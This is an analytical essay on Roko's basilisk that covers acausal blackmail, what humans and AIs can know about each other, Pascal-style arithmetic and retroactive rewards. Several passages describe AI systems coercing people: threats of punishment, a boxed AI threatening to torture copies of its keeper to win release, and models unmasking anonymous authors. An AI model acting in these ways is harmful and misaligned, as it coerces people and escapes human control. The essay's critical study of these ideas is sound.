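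Suppose your neighbour wants to build a fence that would spoil a view worth $2,000 to you. The fence would cost him $500 and give him privacy worth $800, so he would gain $300 by building it. If you pay him $600 not to build it, you are both better off, and this is a trade. Now suppose he has no use for privacy. Building the fence would lose him $500, and he says he will build it only because he hopes you will pay him not to. This is blackmail, though his words and your payment might be the same as in the trade.

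One way to tell a blackmailer from a neighbour who wants a fence for privacy is to ask what he would do if he were certain that you would never pay. Only the neighbour who wants privacy would still build the fence. This test depends on knowing his motives, which a blackmailer has reason to disguise. It is also little help in deciding how two sides should divide the gains from an honest trade, where a demand for too large a share can look like bullying.

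Kokotajlo imagines two AIs, each committed to punishing bullies, that define bullying by different rules for a fair bargain. The first uses the Nash solution, which makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to get. If they have 100 units to divide and the first AI has no use for more than 50, the Nash solution gives each side 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 33 and the second about 67. Each AI insists on the share its own rule gives it, so together they demand about 117 units. Each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

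The basilisk is an easier case because a person who follows Yudkowsky's rule can ignore the threat without first deciding what counts as a fair bargain. Roko's AI would leave people alone if it were certain that nobody would respond, so its threat is blackmail by the test of the fence.

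## Checking what the AI and the person can know about each other

Unlike ordinary blackmail, the basilisk argument involves no explicit threat, so each side has to work out what the other will do. The person has to expect punishment, and this expectation has to depend on what the AI will actually do. Otherwise the AI gains nothing by punishing anyone. The AI also has to know that this expectation would lead the person to help. The story of Alice and Bob takes the person's knowledge for granted, since Alice has read Bob's whole program.

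### What a person can know about the AI

In 2014 Yudkowsky argued that no human is in Alice's position. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a set of answers for frightened LessWrong readers, reproduces his statement. His argument starts from the AI's best outcome, in which people believe in the punishment and help, and the AI then saves its resources by punishing nobody. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where you do best by convincing the other player that you will cooperate only if they do, and then defecting.

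The AI has a reason to carry out its threat only if you can tell an AI that would punish you from one that is bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

Suppose that a person's help is worth $1,000 to the AI and that punishing someone who doesn't help costs it $10. The percentages below are invented.

| What people know | Share who help a real punisher | Share who help a bluffer | AI's average gain per person if it punishes | AI's average gain per person if it bluffs |
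|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have read its program | 100% | 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| They have a faint idea of what it will do | 31% | 30% | $303.10 | $300 |
| They are only guessing | 30% | 30% | $293 | $300 |

If people are only guessing, the AI loses $7 per person by carrying out its threats. The middle row is less comforting, because when punishment costs so little, it is worthwhile once AIs that carry out their threats get about 0.7 percentage points more help than AIs that bluff. The threat could work even if people didn't understand the AI well, as long as their expectations depended slightly on what it would really do.

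A person with only a vague idea of an AI can't learn from that idea what the real AI would do. If they followed a program line by line, their conclusion would depend on how the program was written. But when they imagine a superintelligence that punishes people, they supply the punishment themselves, and they would imagine the same thing today whether the real AI was going to punish, bluff or forgive.

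*Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that you would want a brain at least the size of a planet to simulate an AI closely enough to make a specific deal with it. The size is a guess, and agents may not need to simulate each other. The article quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who points out that two agents simulating each other would have to simulate each other's simulations, and so on without end. He thinks they could reach agreement with much less computation by writing short proofs about each other.

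One of his tools is Payor's lemma, in which □*x* means "there is a proof of *x*". By the lemma, if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is a theorem, then so is *x*. This holds because *x* implies □*x* → *x*, so a proof of *x* gives a proof of □*x* → *x*, which by the assumption gives *x*. This proves □*x* → *x*, and applying the assumption to that proof gives *x* itself. If *x* means "we both keep the deal", two agents can be sure of each other through a proof of a few lines, without an endless chain of simulations.

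So the lack of a planet-sized brain may not protect people. But the lemma starts from a theorem about how the agents decide, and proving such a theorem about an AI requires its code or a reliable description of it. Nobody has either, because the AI has not been designed.

Some people who still worry reply that they need to be right about only one small part of the AI's reasoning. You can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but you can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, they say, the argument for punishing people is simple enough for a human to understand, and a superintelligence would follow it.

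However, the argument for bluffing is just as simple, and a superintelligence would understand it too. You can know both arguments and still not know which one it would act on. With Stockfish, you know the rules of chess and can check your prediction against any number of games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence decide what to do about a threat that failed.

Thousands of people sharing the same rough idea of the AI doesn't make that idea more accurate. When a crowd guesses the number of beans in a jar, the average is often good because everyone has seen the jar and their mistakes partly cancel out. People who fear the basilisk mostly got their idea of it from Roko's post or from retellings, and none of them has seen the AI. A larger crowd also multiplies the AI's gains and losses equally, so if bluffing is the better choice against one person who is guessing, it is also better against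 a million. The AI might read about the basilisk and be influenced by it, but its behaviour would then depend on what people had imagined, while the threat requires people's expectations to depend on the AI.

Yudkowsky said he was withholding other objections in case this one had a flaw, but nobody can evaluate them until he publishes them. This objection also applies only to humans. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that this kind of blackmail probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what will happen once AIs exist and the argument no longer applies.

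### What the AI can learn from someone's writing

It seems easier for the AI to know the person than for the person to know the AI, because the AI could read everything the person left behind. Whether those records would be enough depends on whether the AI is trying to identify the writer, predict their choices or rebuild their mind.

Models are already good at identifying writers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the writer of a single text without web access or a list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, though neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its success depended on how familiar it was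 with the writer. In a test with five attempts at each comment, it was right every time for 92.7% of comments by the users most familiar to it, but for only 0.4% of comments by users who were completely unfamiliar.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The reasons it gave were often nonsense. It could not identify her friends who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes guessed other people in the same circle.

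An AI that can search the web has further ways to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities. An AI agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had not been trying to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most.

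A superintelligence could therefore probably find out who wrote many of today's anonymous posts about it. This supports the basilisk argument's claim that the AI could discover who knew of it. But the AI couldn't tell from a name alone whether that person would have helped if they had expected punishment.

In 2026 Michael Dickens, who is involved in the LessWrong and effective altruism communities, asked three chatbots to predict whether he would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. He couldn't remember ever having written about the problem in public. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that he would take one box at 80%, based on the people he associated with and a link he had once posted to a discussion of functional decision theory. ChatGPT estimated 70–80% on similar grounds. Gemini also predicted one box, but it cited a blog post he had never written, "A Critique of Causal Decision Theory",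 and gave a broken link to it.

All three were right that Dickens favours taking one box. But one-boxers outnumber two-boxers on LessWrong by about nine to one, so anyone who knew only which forum he read could have made the same guess. MacAskill's predictor similarly goes by whether people are Scottish or English. If Dickens had privately changed his mind, the chatbots could not have detected it. And even a correct prediction that he would take one box doesn't show whether he would give in to blackmail, because many one-boxers think you should refuse.

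Researchers have run larger tests with "digital twins", language models that receive a long record of one person's answers and try to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions, including many about personality, reasoning and money. They then put new questions to the humans and their twins in 19 studies. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were relative to the length of the scale, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. They also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same, using a correlation that would be 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the twins did no better than chance.

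| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model alone, with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The long record improved the correlation somewhat, but the twins' answers were hardly more accurate than those based on only 14 basic facts. These twins had looked much more impressive in an earlier test, where they were 88% as accurate as people answering the same questions twice. But nobody had compared them with models that knew only the basic facts.

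Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used the same collection of twins to recreate 12 behavioural experiments. The twins were poor at predicting which people would differ from the average, with a median correlation of only 0.028. In an experiment on how a question's framing affects the answer, the average effect was only somewhat larger for the twins than for the humans, but the twins did not predict which individuals would show it (the correlation was 0.003). Newer models were not much better. On questions about political opponents, the average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, and fell slightly between two versions of Qwen.

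Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, and a superintelligence would presumably learn far more from the same answers. But it couldn't learn what the answers don't contain. A few hundred blog posts may contain no evidence of how their author would respond to a threat they had never taken seriously.

People's ignorance of the AI protects them more than the AI's ignorance of them does, because an AI with a single policy for everyone wouldn't need to tell people apart.

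### Punishing a copy of someone who has died

To punish people who had already died, the AI would have to rebuild them, but it wouldn't need a copy to punish someone still alive. Doubts about copies therefore shouldn't reassure a reader who expects to be alive when the AI arrives.

*Roko's basilisk* argues that the information needed to rebuild a dead person no longer exists, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy. The AI would have to undo the decay that scattered the structure of the person's brain. Most people leave behind only records, photographs and some writing. If these settled everything about you except 100 independent yes-or-no facts, more than a million trillion trillion different people would fit the description. If the AI picked one of them, it would almost certainly punish someone other than you. If it simulated them all, nearly all the suffering would fall on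 people who had never lived.

A threat against even a perfect copy of you matters only if you have reason to care what happens to the copy. Yudkowsky thinks you do, because no instance of a mind has a special claim to be the original. *Roko's basilisk* traces this idea to 1990s discussions on the Extropians mailing list, which Yudkowsky frequented. The article suggests that accepting the idea is, in principle, an arbitrary choice that gives anyone who can copy you a lot of power over you. It also says that if you reject the idea, the threat becomes meaningless and the AI has no reason to carry it out. But the threat could still work if you thought of the copy as a different person, because you might help the AI to spare them, just as you might pay a ransom for a stranger.

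Having new experiences next year won't stop you from being you. This counts against another objection in the article, that the copy might no longer be a copy of you because it would experience something you never did. A better objection is that Yudkowsky's view applies to an accurate copy of a mind, and a reconstruction based on someone's writing would probably be far less accurate.

### If you might already be the copy

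In Stuart Armstrong's story, a boxed AI threatens to torture copies of its keeper if he refuses to release it, so he has to wonder whether he is one of the copies. If the AI has made a million copies, 1,000,001 people have the same memories, and only one of them is the original.

The philosopher Adam Elga discusses a similar case, in which Dr Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender. By the same rule, the keeper should put his chance of being the original at one in 1,000,001. If he is a copy, refusing will cause his torture in the ordinary sense, so even a causal decision theorist has reason to be afraid.

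But the keeper has only the AI's word that the copies exist, and the AI could say this even if it were false. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that it is telling the truth, Elga's rule makes his chance of being a copy slightly less than 1%. Some commenters on Armstrong's post also doubted that an AI could copy a man's mind after only exchanging text with him. Even if they are right, the keeper can't rule out being a simulation, because a simulated person with invented memories would have no way to tell that they were inaccurate.

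The same idea applies to the basilisk if a future superintelligence simulates people in the 2020s who are reading about it, and punishes the ones who then do nothing to help. You could be one of the simulated people. If so, the AI already exists, and any punishment would come after your choice and because of it.

The chance that you are a simulation gives you an ordinary causal reason to fear the AI, but it gives the AI no such reason to threaten you. Armstrong's AI has one because its keeper has not yet decided whether to do what it wants. The people who could have hastened the superintelligence decided long ago, and a simulated reader can't hasten it because it is already running the simulation. Your obedience would help the AI only if your decision also settled what the original person had done, so the AI would still need the non-causal reasoning that the simulation seemed to make unnecessary.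 It would also need an accurate copy, since an inaccurate copy's choice is weak evidence of what the original did.

*Roko's basilisk* points out that the AI could not prove that it wasn't in a simulation either. A more powerful AI might be running one, perhaps to see whether it would torture people. The article suggests that it would be more logical for the AI to believe it was in such a simulation. That is too strong, because nobody knows how likely such a test is or what behaviour it would reward. But an AI that expected people to obey because they might be in a simulation should take seriously the possibility that it is in one too.

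### What evidence would meet the condition

Researchers could test whether people can tell real threats from bluffs. They could build pairs of AI agents that make identical threats, where only one agent in each pair carries out its threats after they fail. They could then give people descriptions of the agents and ask which was which. If people did better than chance, some descriptions would contain enough information to identify a bluff. This would show that people could do the same with a superintelligence only if they could have such descriptions of it before it existed.

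The digital twin studies offer a way to test what an AI can know about people. A model would have to predict how particular individuals would respond to a demand both with and without a threat, and do much better than a model given only their age, income and politics. Showing that it could rebuild a mind would take stronger evidence. For example, a reconstruction based on someone's public writing might correctly answer questions about a private diary that the AI had never been given. Identifying who wrote an anonymous review is not evidence of either ability.

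The first people who could predict a superintelligence well enough might be the developers about to finish building it. They could read its code, run early versions and watch what it did when its threats failed. But by that stage the AI could probably threaten them directly by sending a message.

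## Weighing small probabilities and AIs with opposite demands

The earlier objections make the basilisk unlikely, but they don't rule it out. You might think there is a small chance that a logical decision theory is right, that an AI will follow it, and that people know enough about that AI for its threat to work. If the punishment is terrible enough, even a small chance of it may seem to justify a large sacrifice.

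### How a huge penalty outweighs a small chance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* explains that the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used this reasoning to argue that betting on God was rational even if God probably didn't exist, because the possible benefit was so vast. To find the expected value of a bet, you multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. If heaven is worth an infinite amount, any chance of it above zero is also worth an infinite amount, which is more than you could lose by living a religious life.

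If the reward for being a believer is infinite, half of it is still infinite, so tossing a coin to decide whether to become a believer seems to be worth as much as becoming one. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) avoids this result by using surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite amount is smaller than the whole.

Pascal's mugging needs only finite payoffs. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising his offer until it reaches a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal works out that even a tiny chance of this is worth more than his wallet, and hands the wallet over.

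The mugger can also use threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Someone tells it that he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. The AI might comply even if it thought there was only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he could do it.

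These sums work only if the mugger's credibility falls more slowly than his promises or threats grow. If doubling the reward makes him half as likely to deliver it, the expected value stays the same. The basilisk argument has a similar weakness, since the AI may have less reason to carry out a harsher punishment.

### Roko's one in 500

Roko thought the chance was small but not tiny, "more like 1/500", as he put it in a December 2010 comment quoted in *Roko's basilisk*. He wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the basilisk, and wrote that they had enabled him to do himself a great deal of potential harm, even after multiplying by that probability. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 units on some scale of how bad things are for you. At one in 500, the expected penalty is 2,000 units, so by this reasoning you should help the AI if helping is less bad for you than that.

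Roko's remark included no calculation, but such a figure is easy to reach. If the threat requires nine independent conditions and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is one in 512. If each has a 10% chance, the figure is one in a billion. *Roko's basilisk* lists about a dozen conditions and stresses that each extra one makes the story less likely. This is correct, but multiplying separate guesses can make the result too low, because the conditions may tend to be true together. For example, an AI that could rebuild a person's mind could probably also predict what that person would do.

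When a commenter on the original post thought that even one in a billion was too high, Roko asked why it should be so small, and added that the 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake could outweigh a probability of that size. He used similar arithmetic in *Best career models for doing research?*, the LessWrong discussion in which he gave the figure of one in 500. He assumed that a superintelligence would decide the fate of 80 billion galaxies in 100 years' time, and that the chance of a good outcome fell steadily the longer people delayed. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay would lose about 25 galaxies. He accepted that he should probably reduce this figure tenfold, because many of the galaxies are too far away to reach. Another commenter pointed out that aliens might make good use of the galaxies.

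These numbers of lives measure how much good an altruist might do by reducing existential risk. They might also give a utilitarian AI a stronger motive to threaten people. But they don't make the punishment worse for you, so you can't multiply your expected loss by 10<sup>50</sup>.

### AIs that punish people for helping

The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that it allows for only one god. A different god might reward other believers, or punish people who believed only in the hope of a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes people for betting on him and rewards those who don't.

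Yudkowsky raised the same objection to the basilisk in the original discussion, noting that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite aims. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and accepted that rival possibilities refute both.

An AI with opposite demands could have several motives. It might hate having been created, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story. It might want to deter people from helping a rival AI get built first. Or it might punish anyone who gives in to threats, to make blackmail less profitable, much as a government might fine companies for paying ransoms.

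Let *p*₁ be the chance of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, and *p*₂ the chance of one that punishes people who did. Suppose, for illustration, that either punishment means a loss of 1,000,000 units and helping means a loss of *c* units. Your expected loss is then *c* + *p*₂ × 1,000,000 if you help and *p*₁ × 1,000,000 if you don't. Helping therefore lowers your expected loss only if (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × 1,000,000 is greater than *c*.

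Here are the results when *p*₁ is Roko's one in 500, or 0.2%, and helping costs 100 units.

| Chance of an AI that punishes helpers (*p*₂) | (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × 1,000,000 | Net gain from helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 1,900 | Help |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | Help |
| 0.189% | 110 | 10 | Help |
| 0.191% | 90 | −10 | Don't help |
| 0.2% | 0 | −100 | Don't help |
| 0.21% | −100 | −200 | Don't help |

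The advice changes when *p*₂ rises from 0.189% to 0.191%, a difference of two in 100,000. Nobody can estimate the motives of an AI that doesn't exist yet with anything like that precision.

A harsher punishment doesn't strengthen the argument. If both AIs inflict a penalty of a billion units, helping is worthwhile when *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂ by more than one in ten million. But if *p*₂ is larger by one in 100,000, helping increases your expected loss by 10,000 units, on top of what you give up to help. The harsher the punishment, the more it matters which AI is more likely, and the harder it is to estimate the probabilities precisely enough to tell.

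Rivalry between AIs can weaken the threat even if none of them punishes people for helping. Suppose 100 equally likely AIs share the 0.2% probability, and each spares only the people who helped it. Helping one of them reduces your expected loss by 20 units, but you lose 100 units by helping. This calculation also leaves out the harm to other people. Successful help makes a punishing AI more likely to exist, which puts everyone who didn't help in greater danger.

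The objection does not prove that you should never help, because someone confident that *p*₂ is only 0.1% would still do better by helping. *Surreal Decisions* reaches a similar conclusion about Pascal's wager. When there are several possible gods, the right bet depends crucially on how likely you think each one is, so the wager can't give you a reason for belief that bypasses the evidence. In Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the ambitious version of the objection meets "a defeat", although the subtitle also includes "a resurrection". The modest version is enough to cause difficulty for the basilisk's supporters, who need evidence that *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂.

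### Whether the opposite threats cancel out

People who still fear the basilisk reply that the two sides are not symmetrical. Pascal's rival gods could be anything, and they need not have any connection with our world. The basilisk would be a machine that people built on Earth, perhaps only a few decades after its victims first worried about it. Ordinary cause and effect would connect it to them, and some of them might still be alive.

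This is a good reason to take a powerful AI more seriously than an arbitrary god. But people on Earth would also build the AI that punishes helpers, so the same reason raises *p*₁ and *p*₂ alike. If both became ten times larger, so would the difference between them. The decision would matter more, but you would be no closer to knowing which choice was right.

A more promising argument is that AIs with very different goals might all prefer that people had helped to create them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if you exist. An AI would need a more unusual goal to wish that people hadn't helped. However, each AI would want people to have helped create it in particular. An engineer who speeds up one company's AI may prevent a rival company's AI from ever becoming important, which the rival AI would consider worse than if the engineer had done nothing.

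The basilisk's fame is probably a better reason to think that *p*₁ is larger. Far more people have heard of an AI that punishes those who don't help than of one that punishes those who do, so an AI that wants to influence people has more to gain from the familiar threat. But people can't tell from a threat's fame whether it is a bluff, and an AI that hates its makers may punish them whether or not they expected it.

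People can also mistake the basilisk's fame for evidence that it is likely. *Roko's basilisk* warns against picking one AI out of a huge range of possibilities and treating it as likely because someone has described it. The article goes too far when it adds that, for practical purposes, readers know no more about the motives of future AIs than they did before. Most goals give an AI some reason to want to exist, which is useful to know but isn't enough to show whom the AI would punish.

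The other part of the reply is that competing AIs might coordinate. If an AI can influence people in its past through their predictions of it, then AIs that never meet should be able to make deals in a similar way. Since contradictory threats would be bad for all of them, they could agree to spare anyone who had helped any of them. The engineer would then no longer need to guess which AI people would eventually build.

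But the AIs could also agree to threaten nobody, which would save them all the resources needed to punish people. An AI that cared about humans could offer the others something in return for leaving humans alone. And if the AIs did agree on a joint demand, it could influence people today only if they knew what it was. Coordination might therefore make *p*₁ larger or smaller, and nobody has shown which is more likely.

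Supporters of the reply are right that nobody should assume the two probabilities are exactly equal, but they have not shown which is larger or by how much. What a person would give up to help is the only part of the calculation they can measure with any confidence.

### How much a tiny chance should count

If you have allowed for AIs with opposite demands and still think there is a very small chance the threat is real, you have to decide whether a tiny chance of a vast harm should guide your life.

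*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. He then offers a chance of about 99.8% of 100 years, and so on. Every exchange multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work, so you keep accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

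Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive features. A "timid" theory sometimes allows you to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A "reckless" theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a minute chance of something good enough. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

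The same choice arises for suffering. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a long enough ordeal. Someone who devotes their life to appeasing a very unlikely basilisk reasons in roughly this way. A timid person would sometimes refuse to make a possible ordeal vastly shorter if that also made it slightly more likely.

The three main approaches to such cases are to accept the result of the sum, whatever it is, to limit how much any outcome can count, or to ignore very small probabilities. The table applies each approach to two threats, assuming that there are no rival AIs and that helping means giving up 100 units. The limit and the probability cut-off are arbitrary.

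| Approach | 1 in 500 chance of losing 1,000,000 units | 1 in a trillion chance of losing 10<sup>20</sup> units |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the sum | Expected loss 2,000: help | Expected loss 100,000,000: help |
| Count no loss as worse than 1,000,000 units | Expected loss 2,000: help | Expected loss 0.000001: don't help |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 1,000 | Expected loss 2,000: help | Expected loss 0: don't help |

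If you accept Roko's figure, all of these approaches imply that you should help. To avoid that conclusion, you would have to challenge the figure or show that rival AIs offset it. The approaches give different results only for threats that are much less likely and much worse.

Accepting the sum is simple, but it can lead to contradictions. The St Petersburg gamble gives you a half chance of winning 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. You should then prefer the gamble to any prize it could give you, so whatever you won, you should be willing to exchange it for another turn.

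Beckstead and Thomas also show, from weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, and they expect similar problems with infinite harms. This is a problem for the basilisk argument because the basilisk's punishment is apparently finite. Someone who consistently followed the expected-value calculation would have to worry about an eternal hell first, and would then face the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

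A limit on how bad an outcome can be prevents this, but it is hard to defend. An extra year of torture doesn't seem to matter less just because many years have come before it. If 10 billion years of suffering were already close to the limit, you might accept a coin toss that gave you 10<sup>80</sup> years instead of 10 billion on heads, to get one second less of misery on tails. The limit can also make distant events strangely important. If suffering in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit, preventing more of it on Earth would hardly matter.

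The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back at least to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should treat them as zero. But you can divide any event into versions so specific that the probability of each falls below the cut-off. A 50% chance of ten happy years, for example, is made up of countless slightly different ways those years could go. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better rule, which ignores only the most extreme good and bad outcomes, except to break ties. This still gives strange results near the cut-off. With a cut-off of one in 1,000, you would prefer a one in 1,001 chance of centuries of torture to a one in 999 chance of a headache.

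The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that decision theory stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes disregard it without being irrational. You could then dismiss the basilisk without first finding a flawless theory of tiny probabilities. But you would need some other way to decide when decision theory no longer works, or you may discard it whenever you dislike its conclusions.

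Another mistake is to keep the expected-value calculation but invent a probability small enough to give the answer you want. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* gives the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who thought that nuclear energy was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, about two years before he oversaw the building of the first nuclear pile. He may have made the number up, and if he had known that someone would multiply it by the enormous stakes, he could easily have made up a smaller one. Someone who puts the basilisk at one in a trillion just to dismiss it makes the same mistake, as does someone who borrows Roko's one in 500 without asking what it is based on.

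## Judging the version that promises rewards

Promising a reward has the same timing problem as threatening a punishment. Nobody can give the reward until after people have helped, so giving it can't cause them to help. Some people who dismiss the basilisk still hope that a superintelligence, or the people who direct it, will reward anyone who helps now. The reward might be anything from a grateful mention to a galaxy.

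One form of the hope avoids this problem. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests, half in jest, that a humanity spread over millions of galaxies would still study the few people who were alive when AI arrived. He compares them to St Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face and now has churches and a feast day in her honour. Future people might honour their helpers out of gratitude, whether or not anyone had expected it, and even a causal decision theorist can be grateful. But gratitude alone is not enough for a reward meant to influence people today, which works only if they predict it.

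### Hubinger's four schemes

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered such rewards in a forum post comparing four schemes for what to do with the universe's resources if all goes well. His short answer is to ask an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues good ends. He thinks the question is still worth discussing now, because how people expect the resources to be shared affects how they behave today. A later decision can affect their behavior this way only if they are already thinking about it.

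| How to divide the resources | What this encourages people to do now | Hubinger's objection |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to what people already control, including AIs | Seize control of AI and neglect its safety | A moral catastrophe if the owners use their wealth badly |
| Equally among everyone alive | Spread their ideals and create more people who share them | Makes today's people oligarchs over everyone born later |
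| Wherever they do the most good, with no preference for people already alive | Nothing in particular | Present people may not agree to it |
| In proportion to the social value each person created, as judged afterwards | Create social value | People who did good in the past may not go on doing it |

The first scheme resembles the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. *on owning galaxies* attributes that belief to a lack of imagination about what could happen to property rights. One commenter preferred equal shares and thought that anyone who wanted to be generous to future people should give from their own share. Another pointed out that an AI with no preference for existing people might recycle them into happier beings, which would give selfish people a strong reason to prevent the third scheme.

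Hubinger thinks the fourth scheme obviously gives present people the best incentives, and he sometimes considers it when making his own decisions. But he doesn't think an aligned AI should adopt any of the four unchanged. He would prefer some combination of the third and fourth, and expects a superintelligence to think of something better.

A helper can therefore count on only part of the fourth scheme, though even a small part might be generous. A contributor to a later LessWrong discussion wanted someone powerful to promise one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk of catastrophe. At that rate, removing the whole risk would earn 1% of the reachable universe. The contributor knew of no AI company or government that had mentioned such an offer.

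### Why paying for results favours gamblers

One of Hubinger's commenters thought the fourth scheme created bad incentives. Suppose you can take charge of a project with a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance of killing everyone. If you stand aside, somebody else has a 15% chance of saving it. Standing aside is the better choice, but a reward for results may tempt you to take charge, because nobody will be left to penalize you if you fail.

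Suppose the saviour's reward is worth *R* to a selfish person, and what they would receive if somebody else succeeded is worth *r*. Taking charge is then worth 0.10*R* to them and standing aside is worth 0.15*r*, so they take charge whenever *R* is more than one and a half times *r*, which makes everyone's death five percentage points more likely. The commenter suggested a fairly low cap on rewards, so that the person who saved the world got about as much as anyone else in the most helpful 1%. Another remedy would be to reward the good that someone could reasonably have expected to do, given the evidence they had. That would stop overconfident people from being rewarded for luck, but the AI would have to reconstruct what they knew and how well they had reasoned.

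Another problem with rewards alone is that nobody can receive less than nothing, so a selfish person will aim for the largest possible effect on the world and worry too little about whether it will be good. The commenter didn't see how incentives could be perfect without some chance of a hell for people who had been reckless with AI. This brings back the basilisk's punishment, but for rushing to build an AI, which is what the popular version of the basilisk demands.

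Another commenter proposed shrinking people's shares instead. Everyone would start with one share of influence over the future. Someone whose actions killed everyone in two-thirds of the branches of a many-worlds universe would keep a third of a share, and nobody's share could fall below zero. The commenter was following a principle from Yudkowsky's fiction that nobody should ever work out how to make things as bad as possible for somebody else.

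The first commenter replied that this would not deter the gambler. Whether an AI design is safe is mostly the same in every branch, so a plan with a 20% chance of success probably either works in about 99% of branches or kills everyone in about 99%, rather than succeeding in 20% of them. If anyone is alive to judge the gambler, the plan has probably worked in almost every branch, and the gambler keeps nearly the whole share. This is a convincing objection to judging people by outcomes, even when the judge can see every branch.

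### How rewards compare with punishments

An AI that follows causal decision theory has no more reason to reward past help than to punish its absence. A threat requires no punishment if everyone obeys it, whereas a promise requires a reward for everyone who helps. But if a million people have heard of the AI and 1,000 of them help, it would have to punish 999,000 people to carry out the threat and reward only 1,000 to keep the promise. An AI that cares about people would also see the happiness a reward brings as a benefit in itself.

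As with threats, an AI that wants to influence people by promising rewards has a reason to deliver them only if people can distinguish it from an AI that would break its promise. Rewards given out of gratitude don't depend on anyone's predictions, and living people can at least say what they would reward. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects to spend some of whatever resources he has on rewarding people who helped. If humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence well, he thinks there is about a 70% chance that future civilizations will devote a decent amount of resources to such incentives. Another contributor replied that nobody can yet do the calculation that updateless or functional decision theory would require, and that the result might be almost no incentive for people living now.

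Human precedents give little reason to expect payment. When an objector asked Anthropic's model Claude for examples, it listed plenty of statues and prizes named after people but few transfers of money. Most of those transfers, such as reparations, compensated victims. A society with a superintelligence could afford to be much more generous, but people have also struggled to arrange payments in the present. According to *retroactive funding for alignment*, the Impact Markets team spent about two years trying to set up a system to pay for good work after the fact, but could find no funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

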